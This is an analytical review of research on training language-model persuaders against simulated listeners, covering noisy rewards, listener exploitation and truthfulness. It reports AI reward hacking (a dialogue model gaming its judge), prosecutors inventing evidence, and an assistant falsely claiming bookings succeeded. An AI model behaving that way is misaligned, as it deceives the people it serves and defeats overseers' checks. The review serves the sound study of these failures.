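Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what group-relative training does when yes/no rewards are sometimes wrong. Let J be the share of good attempts that receive the reward minus the share of bad attempts that receive it, and let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards. On average, the advantages of good and bad attempts then differ by

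J / σ

Training makes good attempts more common if J is positive and bad attempts more common if J is negative. If J is zero, training drifts. Rad and colleagues confirmed the boundary at zero by deliberately corrupting the rewards while training a small Qwen model to write Python programs.

In the ChangeMyView experiment, J equals kappa, so it was positive for every model. The theory therefore predicts that a persuader trained on any of these listeners would slowly improve. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, close to GPT-5.5's error rate of 41%. It still reached 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, and neither model learned in the usual sense when half the rewards were reversed.

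Comparing messages within a group also wastes many of a listener's judgments. Chen, Chen and Li don't report the most important number here, which is how often a model accepted only the successful reply in a pair. If Gemini's two judgments in each pair were independent, it would rank the pair correctly 21% of the time and wrongly 12% of the time. In the other 67%, it would accept both or reject both, and a persuader would learn nothing. The real share of ties is probably higher, because both replies answer the same post. A listener that gives a rating instead of a yes or no could rank some of these pairs, but nobody has checked whether it would rank them correctly.

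These optimistic predictions also assume that the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that random errors mostly slow learning, but that a model can learn to exploit errors that depend on features of its own text. The errors on ChangeMyView don't look random, because seven of the eight models gave the same answer at least 86% of the time when Chen, Chen and Li repeated the experiment.

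### What persuades posters and what persuades models

Chen, Chen and Li used nine features of the posts and replies to predict persuasion, fitting one statistical model to the people and another to the eight language models combined. The next table gives the odds ratios for the features of the reply. A value above 1 means the feature is associated with more persuasion, and a value below 1 with less.

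| Feature of the reply | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Different vocabulary from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Confident words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Lists and other formatting | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Posters and language models both favoured long replies and replies with links. They differed most over vocabulary. Posters were more often persuaded by replies that used different words from their own, while language models preferred replies that stayed close to the post's wording. Chen, Chen and Li interpret the posters' response as a preference for new content, but overlap in vocabulary is a crude measure of novelty, because someone can raise a new objection in the poster's own words.

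Confident wording had a small positive effect on people and no detectable effect on the models. Chen, Chen and Li also say that models respond to formatting more than people do, but the two values in the table are almost identical. The models' result is statistically significant and the people's result just misses significance, which isn't surprising when there are eight model judgments for every human one.

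Models were also much less likely than people to change their view when the original post was long, and more likely when it often used "I" and "my". These biases should do little harm in group-relative training, because every attempt in a group answers the same listener with the same opening position. But a preference for familiar vocabulary does affect how attempts rank within a group, since the persuader chooses its own words.

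GPT-5.1 also labelled each reply for appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of the models on average. This is the largest gap in the comparison but also one of the least certain, because only about 60 replies (1% of the data) were of this kind. Models were more receptive than people when a reply combined an appeal to credibility with other appeals. Replies with all three kinds of appeal persuaded 57% of posters and 66% of models. This difference is more reliable because there were about 900 such replies, although some of it may come from models that accept most replies of any kind.

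The models' preference for credibility conflicts with Moore and colleagues' finding that human listeners tended to shift less when GPT-5 appealed more to credibility. A persuader that learned to cite its expertise would do well with the simulated listener but might put people off. However, both findings are correlations, because neither study changed the appeals while keeping the rest of the message the same. Posters who give a personal story, for example, may also give better reasons.

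### How much agreement is possible?

A delta is an imperfect record of persuasion. It shows that one person on one forum said publicly that a reply had changed their view. Some posters probably change their minds without saying so, and others may award a delta for a small concession. Some replies counted as unsuccessful did persuade the poster later in the exchange. A good reply may also fail because somebody else made the same point first. Chen, Chen and Li add that the forum's users are probably younger, more political and more often English-speaking than the general population.

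Such noise limits the highest kappa a model can reach. If 20% of the labels in each group were wrong at random, even a model that correctly identified every reply that had persuaded the poster would have a kappa of only 0.6. The study also has no human comparison. Another person reading the same post and reply might predict the poster's reaction no better than GPT-5.5 did.

Every pair of models agreed with each other more than any model agreed with the posters, with kappa between models ranging from 0.190 to 0.548. This could mean that models share a standard that people don't have. But noisy labels could produce the same pattern, because eight models that all recognised good arguments would agree with each other more than with unreliable labels.

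The opposite effects of vocabulary are better evidence of a real difference between models and people. Random errors in the labels would make the effect look weaker among people, but wouldn't turn a preference for familiar words into a preference for new ones. If models do share a standard for judging arguments, a persuader that succeeds with a simulated listener it wasn't trained on may only have learned what models have in common.

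Earlier work on advertising also suggests that predicting persuasion is hard. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of similar tweets that the same company had posted within 45 days, and asked models which one had received more likes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o was right 57% to 58% of the time without examples and up to 62% with ten. These results are close to the ChangeMyView models' 54% to 59%, although a like doesn't mean that anybody changed their mind.

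Singh and colleagues also looked at how expert marketers at a large company had divided more than $10 million among over 1,000 advertisements. Spending on an advertisement had a correlation of at most 0.21 with any measure of its performance. Budgets depend on more than what marketers expect to work, so this is only indirect evidence that experts predict poorly.

Training on real reactions helped a great deal. Singh and colleagues trained Vicuna-1.5, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on 3 million tweets and their likes. Its accuracy on pairs rose to between 76% and 81%, including pairs from companies and periods it hadn't seen. With enough human data, then, even a small model could learn to predict which tweet in a pair got more likes, though general-purpose models had done poorly.

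### People who update differently

People and models could also rank messages differently because they revise their beliefs by different rules. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, used evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey and found that large models roughly follow Bayes' rule by default. People often don't. One of the alternatives that they consider, a model by the economist David Grether, can be written for a choice between guilt and innocence as

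new odds = (strength of evidence)^β × (old odds)^α

Bayes' rule is the case in which α and β are both 1. When β is below 1, people underreact to evidence. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1, and a listener hears one of two pieces of evidence. The weaker piece should double the odds, and the stronger should multiply them by four. A Bayesian listener ends up at 67% after the weaker piece or 80% after the stronger. A listener with a β of 0.5 ends up at 59% or 67%. This listener moves less in both cases, but the stronger evidence is still more persuasive.

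For single messages to a listener with a fixed starting belief, this kind of difference changes the size of the effects but not their order. The order changes when people and models judge the strength of evidence differently, as the ChangeMyView results suggest they do.

### The same persuaders with a script and with people

A simulated listener that can't be flattered may still reward the wrong behaviour. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, by Jared Moore, Ned Cooper and colleagues, compares human persuaders with OpenAI's o3 in a game about choosing between three policies. Each policy has three possible effects, making nine facts in all. The persuader's target doesn't know four of these facts and might, for instance, initially prefer policy C. In that case, it will choose B if it learns everything, but it will choose A, the persuader's favourite, if it learns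 two particular facts and not the ones that favour B.

In the first experiment, the target is a scripted bot. GPT-4o detects whether the persuader has disclosed a fact or asked a question, and a fixed rule then chooses the policy that best fits the bot's assigned values. The bot answers questions honestly but volunteers nothing, and rhetoric has no effect on it. In the second experiment, people play the same role with assigned values. In the third, they use their own values, estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's policy.

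| Target | Values hidden: human persuader | Values hidden: o3 | Values shown: human persuader | Values shown: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Human persuaders were far better than o3 at persuading the bot when the persuader couldn't see what it knew and valued. That advantage disappeared when the targets were real people. o3 led in both cases with real people, but not by a statistically significant margin. Someone who had used the bot to choose a persuader would therefore have rejected o3 for a weakness that hardly mattered with people.

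Asking questions and disclosing only the right facts helps persuade the bot. Against people with assigned, hidden values, o3 averaged 0.4 questions and 4.4 disclosed facts per game, while human persuaders averaged 1.6 questions and 1.9 facts. o3 still won about half of its games. People often volunteered what they wanted to know, so o3 didn't have to ask.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues also calculated what the bot would have chosen after receiving the facts from each human conversation. When the values were assigned and hidden, o3 persuaded 51% of people with messages that would have persuaded the bot 2% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%. If a developer used this bot to train a persuader in groups of four attempts, and each attempt had a 2% chance of success, all four would fail in 92% of groups. The persuader would learn nothing from those groups, although many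 of the messages would have persuaded people.

The people weren't simply being fooled. They made the same choice as the bot in 61% of games, an equally good one in another 20%, and one that served their assigned values better in the remaining 19%. Part of the explanation is that the bot keeps its first preference when two policies look equally good, whereas a person may agree to the persuader's choice because they lose nothing by it.

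Moore, Cooper and colleagues excluded from these results every game in which a person's first choice didn't fit the values that person was assigned or estimated to have. This removed about half of the completed games in the second experiment and 61% in the third, and o3's 94% comes from only 18 games. People who choose consistently may also be easier or harder to persuade than those who don't. This is less of a problem for the comparison between people's choices and the bot's, which uses the same conversations for both.

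## How do persuaders exploit the listener they train on?

A persuader exploits its training listener when its reward on that listener keeps rising while its effect on other listeners stalls or falls. Researchers can check for this without judging which arguments are good, but they need to test the persuader on unseen listeners both before and after training. Some listeners change their views a lot whatever the message, so a high score on one of them may have nothing to do with the training.

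### One training listener, five test listeners

Han and colleagues trained persuaders from two starting models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the listener. The table gives the opinion shift after three turns, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the paper's three sets of test claims. The persuaders did not train on the other two listeners, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. In the "imitation" rows, the model learned to copy its own successful conversations with the training listener, without reinforcement learning.

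| Persuader | Qwen2.5 7B (training listener) | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Imitation | 10.1 | 6.3 | 21.1 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Imitation | 10.5 | 8.4 | 19.1 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

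These figures come from the 2026 version of the paper. It reports 14.7 on the training listener for the Qwen-based persuader trained with plain reinforcement learning, while the 2025 version reported 12.0.

For that persuader, reinforcement learning added 6.3 points on the training listener and 7.5 on Llama 3.1. On Phi-4 it took away 5.3 points, with a loss in all three sets of claims. DeepSeek-R1 moved Phi-4 by about 31 points, so Phi-4 hadn't reached an upper limit. A researcher would have found no exploitation by testing only on Llama 3.1 and a clear case of it by testing only on Phi-4. The average over the three listeners rose from 11.8 to 14.6, which hides the loss on Phi-4.

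Han and colleagues also tested the Qwen-based persuaders on two larger listeners. Plain reinforcement learning raised the shift from 2.5 to 7.7 on Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, and from 4.8 to 10.9 on GPT-4o-mini. The persuader therefore improved on four listeners and got worse on one. Most of what it learned also works on other models, but it lost something that had worked on Phi-4.

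The Llama-based persuader shows no such loss. Plain reinforcement learning added 9.0 points on the training listener, 9.8 on Llama 3.1 and 9.4 on Phi-4, so almost none of the gain seems to depend on which listener it trained on. The Qwen-based persuader was trained with the same reward, claims and listener, so whether a persuader exploits its listener must also depend on something else, such as the starting model or chance variation between training runs. Han and colleagues repeated the tests but not the training, so their results can't separate these two explanations.

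### Was repetition to blame?

One possible cause of the loss on Phi-4 is repetition, which grew during the Qwen-based run despite a small penalty. If repetition doesn't make arguments less persuasive to Qwen2.5, the reward from Qwen2.5 does little to discourage it, and Phi-4 may respond worse to repetition. ToMAP's persuader kept its arguments varied and scored 22.0 on Phi-4, close to the untrained model's score.

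That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because ToMAP also changed what the persuader knew about the listener. Han and colleagues report the growth of repetition only for the Qwen-based runs, so we also can't check whether the Llama-based persuader avoided repetition. A direct test would cut the repeated passages from the messages and show Phi-4 both versions.

The persuader also did worse with its own training listener when conversations lasted ten turns instead of the three used in training, perhaps for the same reason. A persuader can evidently become tuned to the length of its training conversations as well as to the model it talks to.

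ToMAP has a milder problem, in that some of its advantage over plain reinforcement learning looks specific to Qwen models. The advantage was 4.5 points on the training listener and 4.4 on Qwen3-Next, which belongs to the same family. On GPT-4o-mini there was no advantage, and on Llama 3.1 ToMAP did 1.6 points worse. It was well ahead on Phi-4, but only because plain reinforcement learning had lost ground there. With the Llama-based persuader, an advantage of 4.8 points on the training listener shrank to 1.2 on Llama 3.1 and 1.7 on Phi-4. This might be because ToMAP's attitude predictor learned from Qwen2.5's answers.

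### Two more persuaders on unseen listeners

Cheng and You trained their Llama 3.2 persuader against Llama 3.1 8B, then tested it on two listeners it had not trained with. This table shows the average gain over three rounds on their seven-point scale, and includes DeepSeek-R1, which was not trained for the task, for comparison.

| Listener | Untrained | Trained with PPO | Trained with GRPO | DeepSeek-R1 |
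|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (training listener) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

Training with PPO added 0.17 on the training listener, 0.33 on Mistral and 0.06 on Qwen2.5. These raw gains are hard to compare, because even an untrained model with 3 billion parameters moves Mistral by more than a full step. It may be fairer to measure each gain as a share of the gap between the untrained persuader and DeepSeek-R1. PPO closed 16% of that gap on the training listener, 70% on Mistral and 23% on Qwen2.5.

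On this measure, training helped at least as much with new listeners as with the one used in training. Cheng and You conclude that their persuaders don't purely learn to exploit one listener, and the table supports this. The support from Qwen2.5 is weak, however, because on claims from ChangeMyView, both trained versions did slightly worse with that listener than the untrained version did (0.65 and 0.66, compared with 0.69).

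It is less clear what the persuader learned. In the printed example about melting ice, both trained versions wrote far longer messages than the untrained model. If long messages persuade language models more easily in general, a persuader that had learned little except to write more would get results much like those in this table.

Liu and colleagues tested their PROBE-RPO persuader, which had trained only against Qwen3-14B, on 60 of their test scenarios with three listeners. The other persuaders in the table used only a prompt. The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended in full acceptance.

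| Listener | PROBE-RPO persuading | GPT-5.6 Luna persuading | Claude Haiku 4.5 persuading | Qwen3-14B persuading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (training listener) | 51.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 11.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0 | 28.3 | 18.3 | 10.0 |

PROBE-RPO did best with every listener. It scored higher with GPT-5.6 Luna (51.7%) than with the model it had trained on (45.0%), but the gap amounts to four conversations and could easily be chance.

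The table doesn't include results for the untrained Qwen3-4B with each listener, a baseline that is needed to apply the definition of exploitation. The trained persuader does well with all three listeners, but without that baseline we don't know how much of its success with each one came from training. Probably most of it did, since the larger Qwen3-14B won full acceptance from only 10% to 12% of the unseen listeners.

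With one listener, Claude Haiku 4.5, PROBE-RPO's advantage over GPT-5.6 Luna disappears when conditional acceptance is counted along with full acceptance. Both persuaders got one or the other in 76.7% of conversations. PROBE-RPO did better only at turning conditional acceptance into full acceptance, which its training rewarded much more heavily.

The kinds of listener the persuader won over also changed with the model playing the listener. When Qwen3-14B played the listeners, ambivalent ones were the hardest to persuade and fully accepted in one of eight scenarios. In the same eight scenarios, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted in five and Claude Haiku 4.5 in four. Listeners with a threatened identity accepted less often when played by Claude Haiku 4.5 (6 of 20) than by Qwen3-14B (13 of 20). These samples are small, but they suggest that ambivalent listeners seemed hard to persuade more because of Qwen3-14B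 than because of their ambivalence.

All three models also received the same prompt, with the same checklist for deciding when to accept. Changing the model tests whether PROBE-RPO depends on how Qwen3-14B follows the checklist, but a strategy that fits the checklist itself would succeed with any model that follows it. The other two experiments have the same limitation, because they changed only the model and kept the listener's instructions and the rating questions.

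### Weaknesses that models share

It helps to split the gain from training into parts. Let h be the part that comes from arguments that would also move people, s the part that comes from weaknesses common to language models, and q the part that comes from quirks of the training listener alone. Then

gain on the training listener = h + s + q

gain on an unseen listener = h + s

gain with people = h

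Real effects won't add up so neatly, and a point on one listener's scale may not equal a point on another's, but the equations show what testing on an unseen listener can reveal. For the Llama-based persuader with plain reinforcement learning, the gains of 9.0, 9.8 and 9.4 suggest that q is close to zero. That leaves about 9 points to divide between h and s, and every division fits the data equally well. Testing on ten more language models would improve the estimate of the sum but not show how it divides.

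This would matter little if s were small, but there are reasons to doubt that it is. On ChangeMyView, language models agreed with each other more than with the people who had posted, and the models, unlike the posters, preferred familiar vocabulary. Models also tend to raise the same objections. Han and colleagues asked two models from different companies, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-4, why anti-discrimination laws are essential. Both answered, in the same words, that the laws act as a "deterrent against discriminatory practices". A persuader that has practised on one model's objections will meet them again in the next model, whereas a person may object because of something that happened at work.

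*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) gives evidence that different models share a vulnerability to misleading arguments. It tested nine models with three turns of persuasion on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4o, which kept its correct answers better than the others, started with 55.9% of its answers correct. After three turns of misleading arguments, 27.3% were still correct, about half as many.

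GPT-4o was easier to persuade of correct answers than of false ones, though. It corrected 85% of its mistakes when the arguments favoured the correct answer, and abandoned 51% of its correct answers when the arguments were misleading. Its responses therefore carry some information about which side is right, but even an untrained persuader could earn a reward in about half of the cases by arguing for something false. The paper doesn't put people through the same procedure, so some of this weakness may be human too. In that case it belongs in h, because an argument can have a real effect on people without being a good one.

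### What reward hacking looks like

Papers on persuasion experiments seldom describe in detail what an exploitative message contains, but a paper on a closely related experiment does. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to predict the next line of everyday conversations between people. A judge built on the same model compared each prediction with the line the person had actually written, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information.

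When the model reasoned privately before each reply, its score rose to about 1.8 out of 2. Two annotators then compared its lines with the real ones without knowing which was which. The model trained on the judge's scores won none of these comparisons, while the untrained model had won 36.5%.

The model's replies had become very long and polite. It kept affirming what the other speaker had said, asked needless questions and sometimes copied recent lines word for word. Some replies contained several alternatives in brackets, presumably because a judge looking for the content of the real reply is more likely to find it among several guesses. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model then found other tricks.

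The researchers had checked the small judge beforehand against Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use in training. The two judges' scores on 100 samples had a correlation above 0.5. Yet the tricks that worked on the small judge worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, because the judges' reasonably good agreement about ordinary replies didn't extend to the strange replies that training produced.

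A check on a simulated listener can miss the messages a trained persuader will send if it only covers messages from an untrained one. Cheng and You had people confirm that their receiver's reactions were plausible, but the conversations came from DeepSeek-R1, which had never trained against that receiver. Han and colleagues did better in this respect, because their experts read conversations with the finished ToMAP persuader.

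A judge that scores predictions differs from a listener whose opinion changes, so some of these tricks may not appear in persuasion, though length and repetition have appeared with both.

### Do several listeners help?

The obvious remedy is to train on more than one listener model. El and Zou used twenty personas, but GPT-4o-mini played all of them, so a quirk of that model could affect every persona. The three experiments that tested persuaders on unseen listeners each used a single listener model for training, so we can't tell from them how much a mixture would help.

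How the listeners' rewards are combined would matter a good deal. Suppose one message moves each of three listeners by 2 points, and another contains a phrase that moves one listener by 9 and the others not at all. The averages are 2 and 3, so training on the average favours the trick. Training on the lowest of the three shifts favours the honest message, by 2 to 0. But if one listener never moved, every message would earn the same reward and the persuader would learn nothing. Training on the median shift avoids both problems in this example.

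A phrase that works on all three listeners wins under any of these rules. Mixing models can reduce q but does not change s. Mixing different kinds of listener might do more, because the repeated sentence that swayed Moore and colleagues' prompted listeners did not sway their Bayesian one.

Developers could also use unseen listeners to decide when to stop training. This would have helped with PROBE-RPO's run at the highest weight on per-turn rewards, where acceptance kept rising in training but fell in the test. But a listener used to choose between versions of a persuader has influenced the result, so the final test needs another unseen listener.

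### Penalties and harder listeners

Penalties target tricks that somebody has already noticed. The length reward in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment led to new tricks, and ToMAP's repetition penalty was too weak to prevent repetition. Liu and colleagues suggest a more general penalty but haven't tried it. They would add a fourth probe, asking the listener whether it feels pressured, and lower the reward when the answer moves towards "Yes". The answer would come from the same simulated listener, so a persuader that can mislead the listener about its openness might also mislead it about pressure.

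Training against a more stubborn listener can make a persuader more dishonest, because honest arguments earn less and dishonest ones become relatively more rewarding. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in historical trials, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. A neutral simulated juror started with a belief in conviction of 0.5, and a stubborn one started at 0.1. The 4-billion-parameter prosecutor used invented evidence in 73% of trials after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all of them after training against the stubborn one.

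The stubborn juror was also easy to persuade. With the same evidence in the files, the untrained prosecutor raised its belief in guilt by 0.49 and the trained one raised it by 0.86, to an average of about 0.96. The juror ended up almost certain of guilt across a hundred different trials, so it was no longer distinguishing strong cases from weak ones, and lowering its initial belief did not fix that. Wei and colleagues got a better balance between persuasion and acceptable methods by combining penalties with written guidance and a small amount of training on clean examples.

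### Training the listener too

Developers can train a listener to resist selectively instead of telling it to resist. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) proposed an early version of this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They generated branching dialogues between language models and used them to train a model to hold its position against misinformation but accept valid corrections. A listener that only learned to resist would reject good arguments along with bad ones, so a persuader trained on it would get no reward for finding the good ones.

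The method depends on knowing the right answer, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used trivia questions, which have one. For a question without a right answer, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, a developer would need records of which arguments move people, and the listener would have to balance accepting and resisting persuasion as people do. People also accept some bad arguments, so a listener trained to respond only to valid ones would reason better than people but imitate them less accurately.

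Another approach is to train the listener alongside the persuader, so that a trick stops working once the listener adapts to it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *IB-RL* that persuaders trained against a fixed counterpart learn its regularities instead of strategies that work more widely. When the researchers trained both sides of a car sales conversation together, each with its own reward and updates, the success rate was 89.6%, compared with 84.6% for the best method that trained only one side.

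*Battling against Tough Resister* treats persuasion as a zero-sum game, in which the persuader's gain is the resister's loss. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. At that point, no easy trick is left that works against the resister. But the resister is rewarded for refusing, so it has no incentive to accept a good argument, and nothing in the game makes it refuse in the same cases as real people.

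Gandhi and colleagues got better results by using human data directly, rewarding their model for assigning a high probability to what people had really said. Its lines won 49.75% of comparisons with the real ones, about the rate expected by chance if annotators couldn't tell which was more natural. A listener trained this way might sound much more like a person and give persuaders fewer chances to exploit a chat assistant's politeness. But it would still be predicting the next line of a conversation, and the everyday dialogues it learned from don't record whether anyone's opinion changed.

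## Does rewarding persuasion make persuaders less truthful?

A persuasion reward depends on how far the listener's opinion moved, regardless of what moved it. If an honest argument raises agreement by 20 points and an invented statistic raises it by 30, the statistic gets the higher reward, and training makes messages like it more common. Wei and colleagues call this kind of objective underspecified. The developer may want honest persuasion but rewards any persuasion, so the persuader can learn whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to find.

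Lying would still be a bad strategy if listeners caught it often enough. Suppose an honest argument raises agreement by 20 points, while the invented statistic raises it by 30 if the listener believes the statistic and lowers it by 10 if the listener recognizes the lie. Inventing the statistic then works better on average as long as the listener catches fewer than one lie in four. Many simulated listeners have little chance of catching any. El and Zou's simulated customers see two sales pitches but not the product description behind them. Wei and colleagues never show their simulated juror the list of evidence, and they state in its prompt that whatever evidence the prosecutor reveals "is always true".

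In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a listener can't check the model's claims. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a booking assistant whose booking tool returned an error. The simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when the assistant mentioned it. After training on these ratings, the assistant claimed that bookings had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

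### Learning from the winning pitch

*Moloch's Bargain* tests whether an audience's choices are enough to make a persuader less honest. El and Zou give Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a source, which is a description of an electronics product, a political candidate's biography or a news article. They prompt the model to write a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post, and to stay faithful to the source. The model writes two versions, and each of the twenty personas writes down its thoughts on both and picks one.

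The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the version that most personas preferred and discards the other. The model then learns to imitate the winner, including the private reasoning it wrote beforehand. With a for the source, w for the winning text and π for the model's probabilities, training minimises

L₁ = −E[log π(w | a)]

This loss is small when the model gives winning texts a high probability. It doesn't include the number of votes, so a win by 11 to 9 counts as much as a win by 20 to 0.

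The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each persona wrote. With m₁ and m₂ for the two versions and t₁ to t₂₀ for the personas' comments, the loss is

L₂ = L₁ − λ · E[log π(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log π(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)]

El and Zou set λ to 1. They expected the model to learn from the comments which parts of a pitch had worked, which it couldn't learn from a choice alone.

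The next table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a trained model's message beat the untrained model's with the simulated audience. A model that had learned nothing would score 50.

| Model and training | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winners only | 50.1 | 52.4 | 55.4 |
| Qwen, winners and comments | 50.5 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Llama, winners only | 56.3 | 54.2 | 52.8 |
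| Llama, winners and comments | 55.9 | 54.9 | 52.4 |

The gains are modest, and Qwen's sales pitches hardly improved at all. Adding the comments helped in elections but made little consistent difference elsewhere.

### More wins and more inventions

El and Zou had GPT-4o check each message on five measures of honesty and harm. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen, winners | Qwen, with comments | Llama before | Llama, winners | Llama, with comments |
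|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism (elections) | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

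The most striking figure in the abstract, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts, or from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. That increase is too large to be explained by random variation in what the model wrote. The 57.1% rise in misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches could be due to chance, because it is an increase from about 9 pitches to 15.

Eighteen of the twenty changes in the table are increases. The two decreases are in Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training even though they won more often. Qwen's sales pitches also depart from the expected pattern, because flagged misrepresentation rose with almost no gain in wins.

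El and Zou's abstract combines results from different training runs, which makes the trade-off between persuasion and truthfulness look neater. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama trained on winners only, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, or about one pitch. The 14.0% figure comes from the version trained with comments. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from the same model.

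The measures also capture less than their labels suggest. A post counts as "disinformation" if it contains any number or quantitative claim that isn't in the source. This catches a post about a bombing in Quetta that put the death toll at 80 when the article said at least 78. But it would also catch a correct number from the model's general knowledge, and it would miss a false claim without a number. The populism label covers phrases such as "take back", which are more a matter of style than of truth. A pitch counts as misrepresentation if it recommends or justifies an unfair or deceptive practice, which is an odd test of whether the pitch itself is deceptive. The test is meant to catch pitches like one in which the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

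El and Zou compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on 20 examples per measure. The labels matched well except for unsafe encouragement, where GPT-4o missed four of ten cases.

### A second audience and a missing control

When the experiment used demographic profiles instead of biographies, the average gains in sales and elections were larger. Populism and misrepresentation rose in every trained model, but 7 of the 12 results on the other three measures were decreases. If winning depended on dishonesty, the larger gains should have come with more dishonesty.

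The starting rates also varied between the two experiments. The untrained Qwen model's instructions don't describe its audience, so its rate of disinformation in social media posts should have been the same in both, but it was 1.66% in one and 2.70% in the other. After training with comments, the rate was 4.79% both times, a rise of 188.6% from the first starting rate and 77.4% from the second. Llama's decrease from 7.78% to 5.53% would also nearly disappear with the other starting rate, 5.86%. El and Zou ran each check three times, but this shows only how consistently GPT-4o labels messages, not how much the results would vary with new messages or a new training run.

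El and Zou report no control model given the same training on messages chosen at random instead of by the audience's vote. Without one, we can't tell how much of the change comes from what the audience preferred and how much from the fine-tuning itself, which might make a model less likely to follow instructions such as staying faithful to the source.

A short calculation suggests that this gap matters. Each winner came from a pair of messages by the untrained model. If that model invents numbers in 1.66% of its posts, and every post with an invented number wins, then the share of winners with invented numbers is

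1 − (1 − 0.0166)² ≈ 3.3%

A model that imitated the winners perfectly would therefore invent numbers in at most about 3.3% of posts, but Qwen reached 3.97% with one method and 4.79% with the other. The true starting rate may have been higher. At 2.70%, the limit would be 5.3%, and the audience's choices could explain the whole rise. The model might also have learned something broader from the winners, such as that specific details win votes, and then made up details when the source had none. Or fine-tuning might have caused some of the rise regardless of which messages won. A control would separate this last explanation from the other two. El and Zou could also have counted how often messages with invented numbers beat messages without them, to test directly whether the audience rewarded invention.

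### Prosecutors who invent evidence

Wei and colleagues' experiment with simulated prosecutors measures dishonesty more directly. Because each of their trials, which London's Old Bailey heard between 1674 and 1913, has a fixed list of evidence, a judge model can check whether a prosecutor's claim has any basis, which is much harder in an open debate about the minimum wage. The juror, played by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, states its probability of guilt after each of three rounds. The reward is

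r = final probability − starting probability + 0.1 × format

The prompt tells the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it is.

Wei and colleagues use a list of 42 persuasion strategies and count 11 of them as misaligned. Four distort the facts through false information, misrepresentation of real evidence, false promises or rumours. The other seven put pressure on the listener. They include threats, impersonating an authority, misstating the burden of proof, and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what to conclude or what probability to report. The 31 acceptable strategies include logical argument and expert endorsement. They also include time pressure, appeals to guilt or fear, and playing to confirmation bias, so a persuader can be quite manipulative and still count as aligned.

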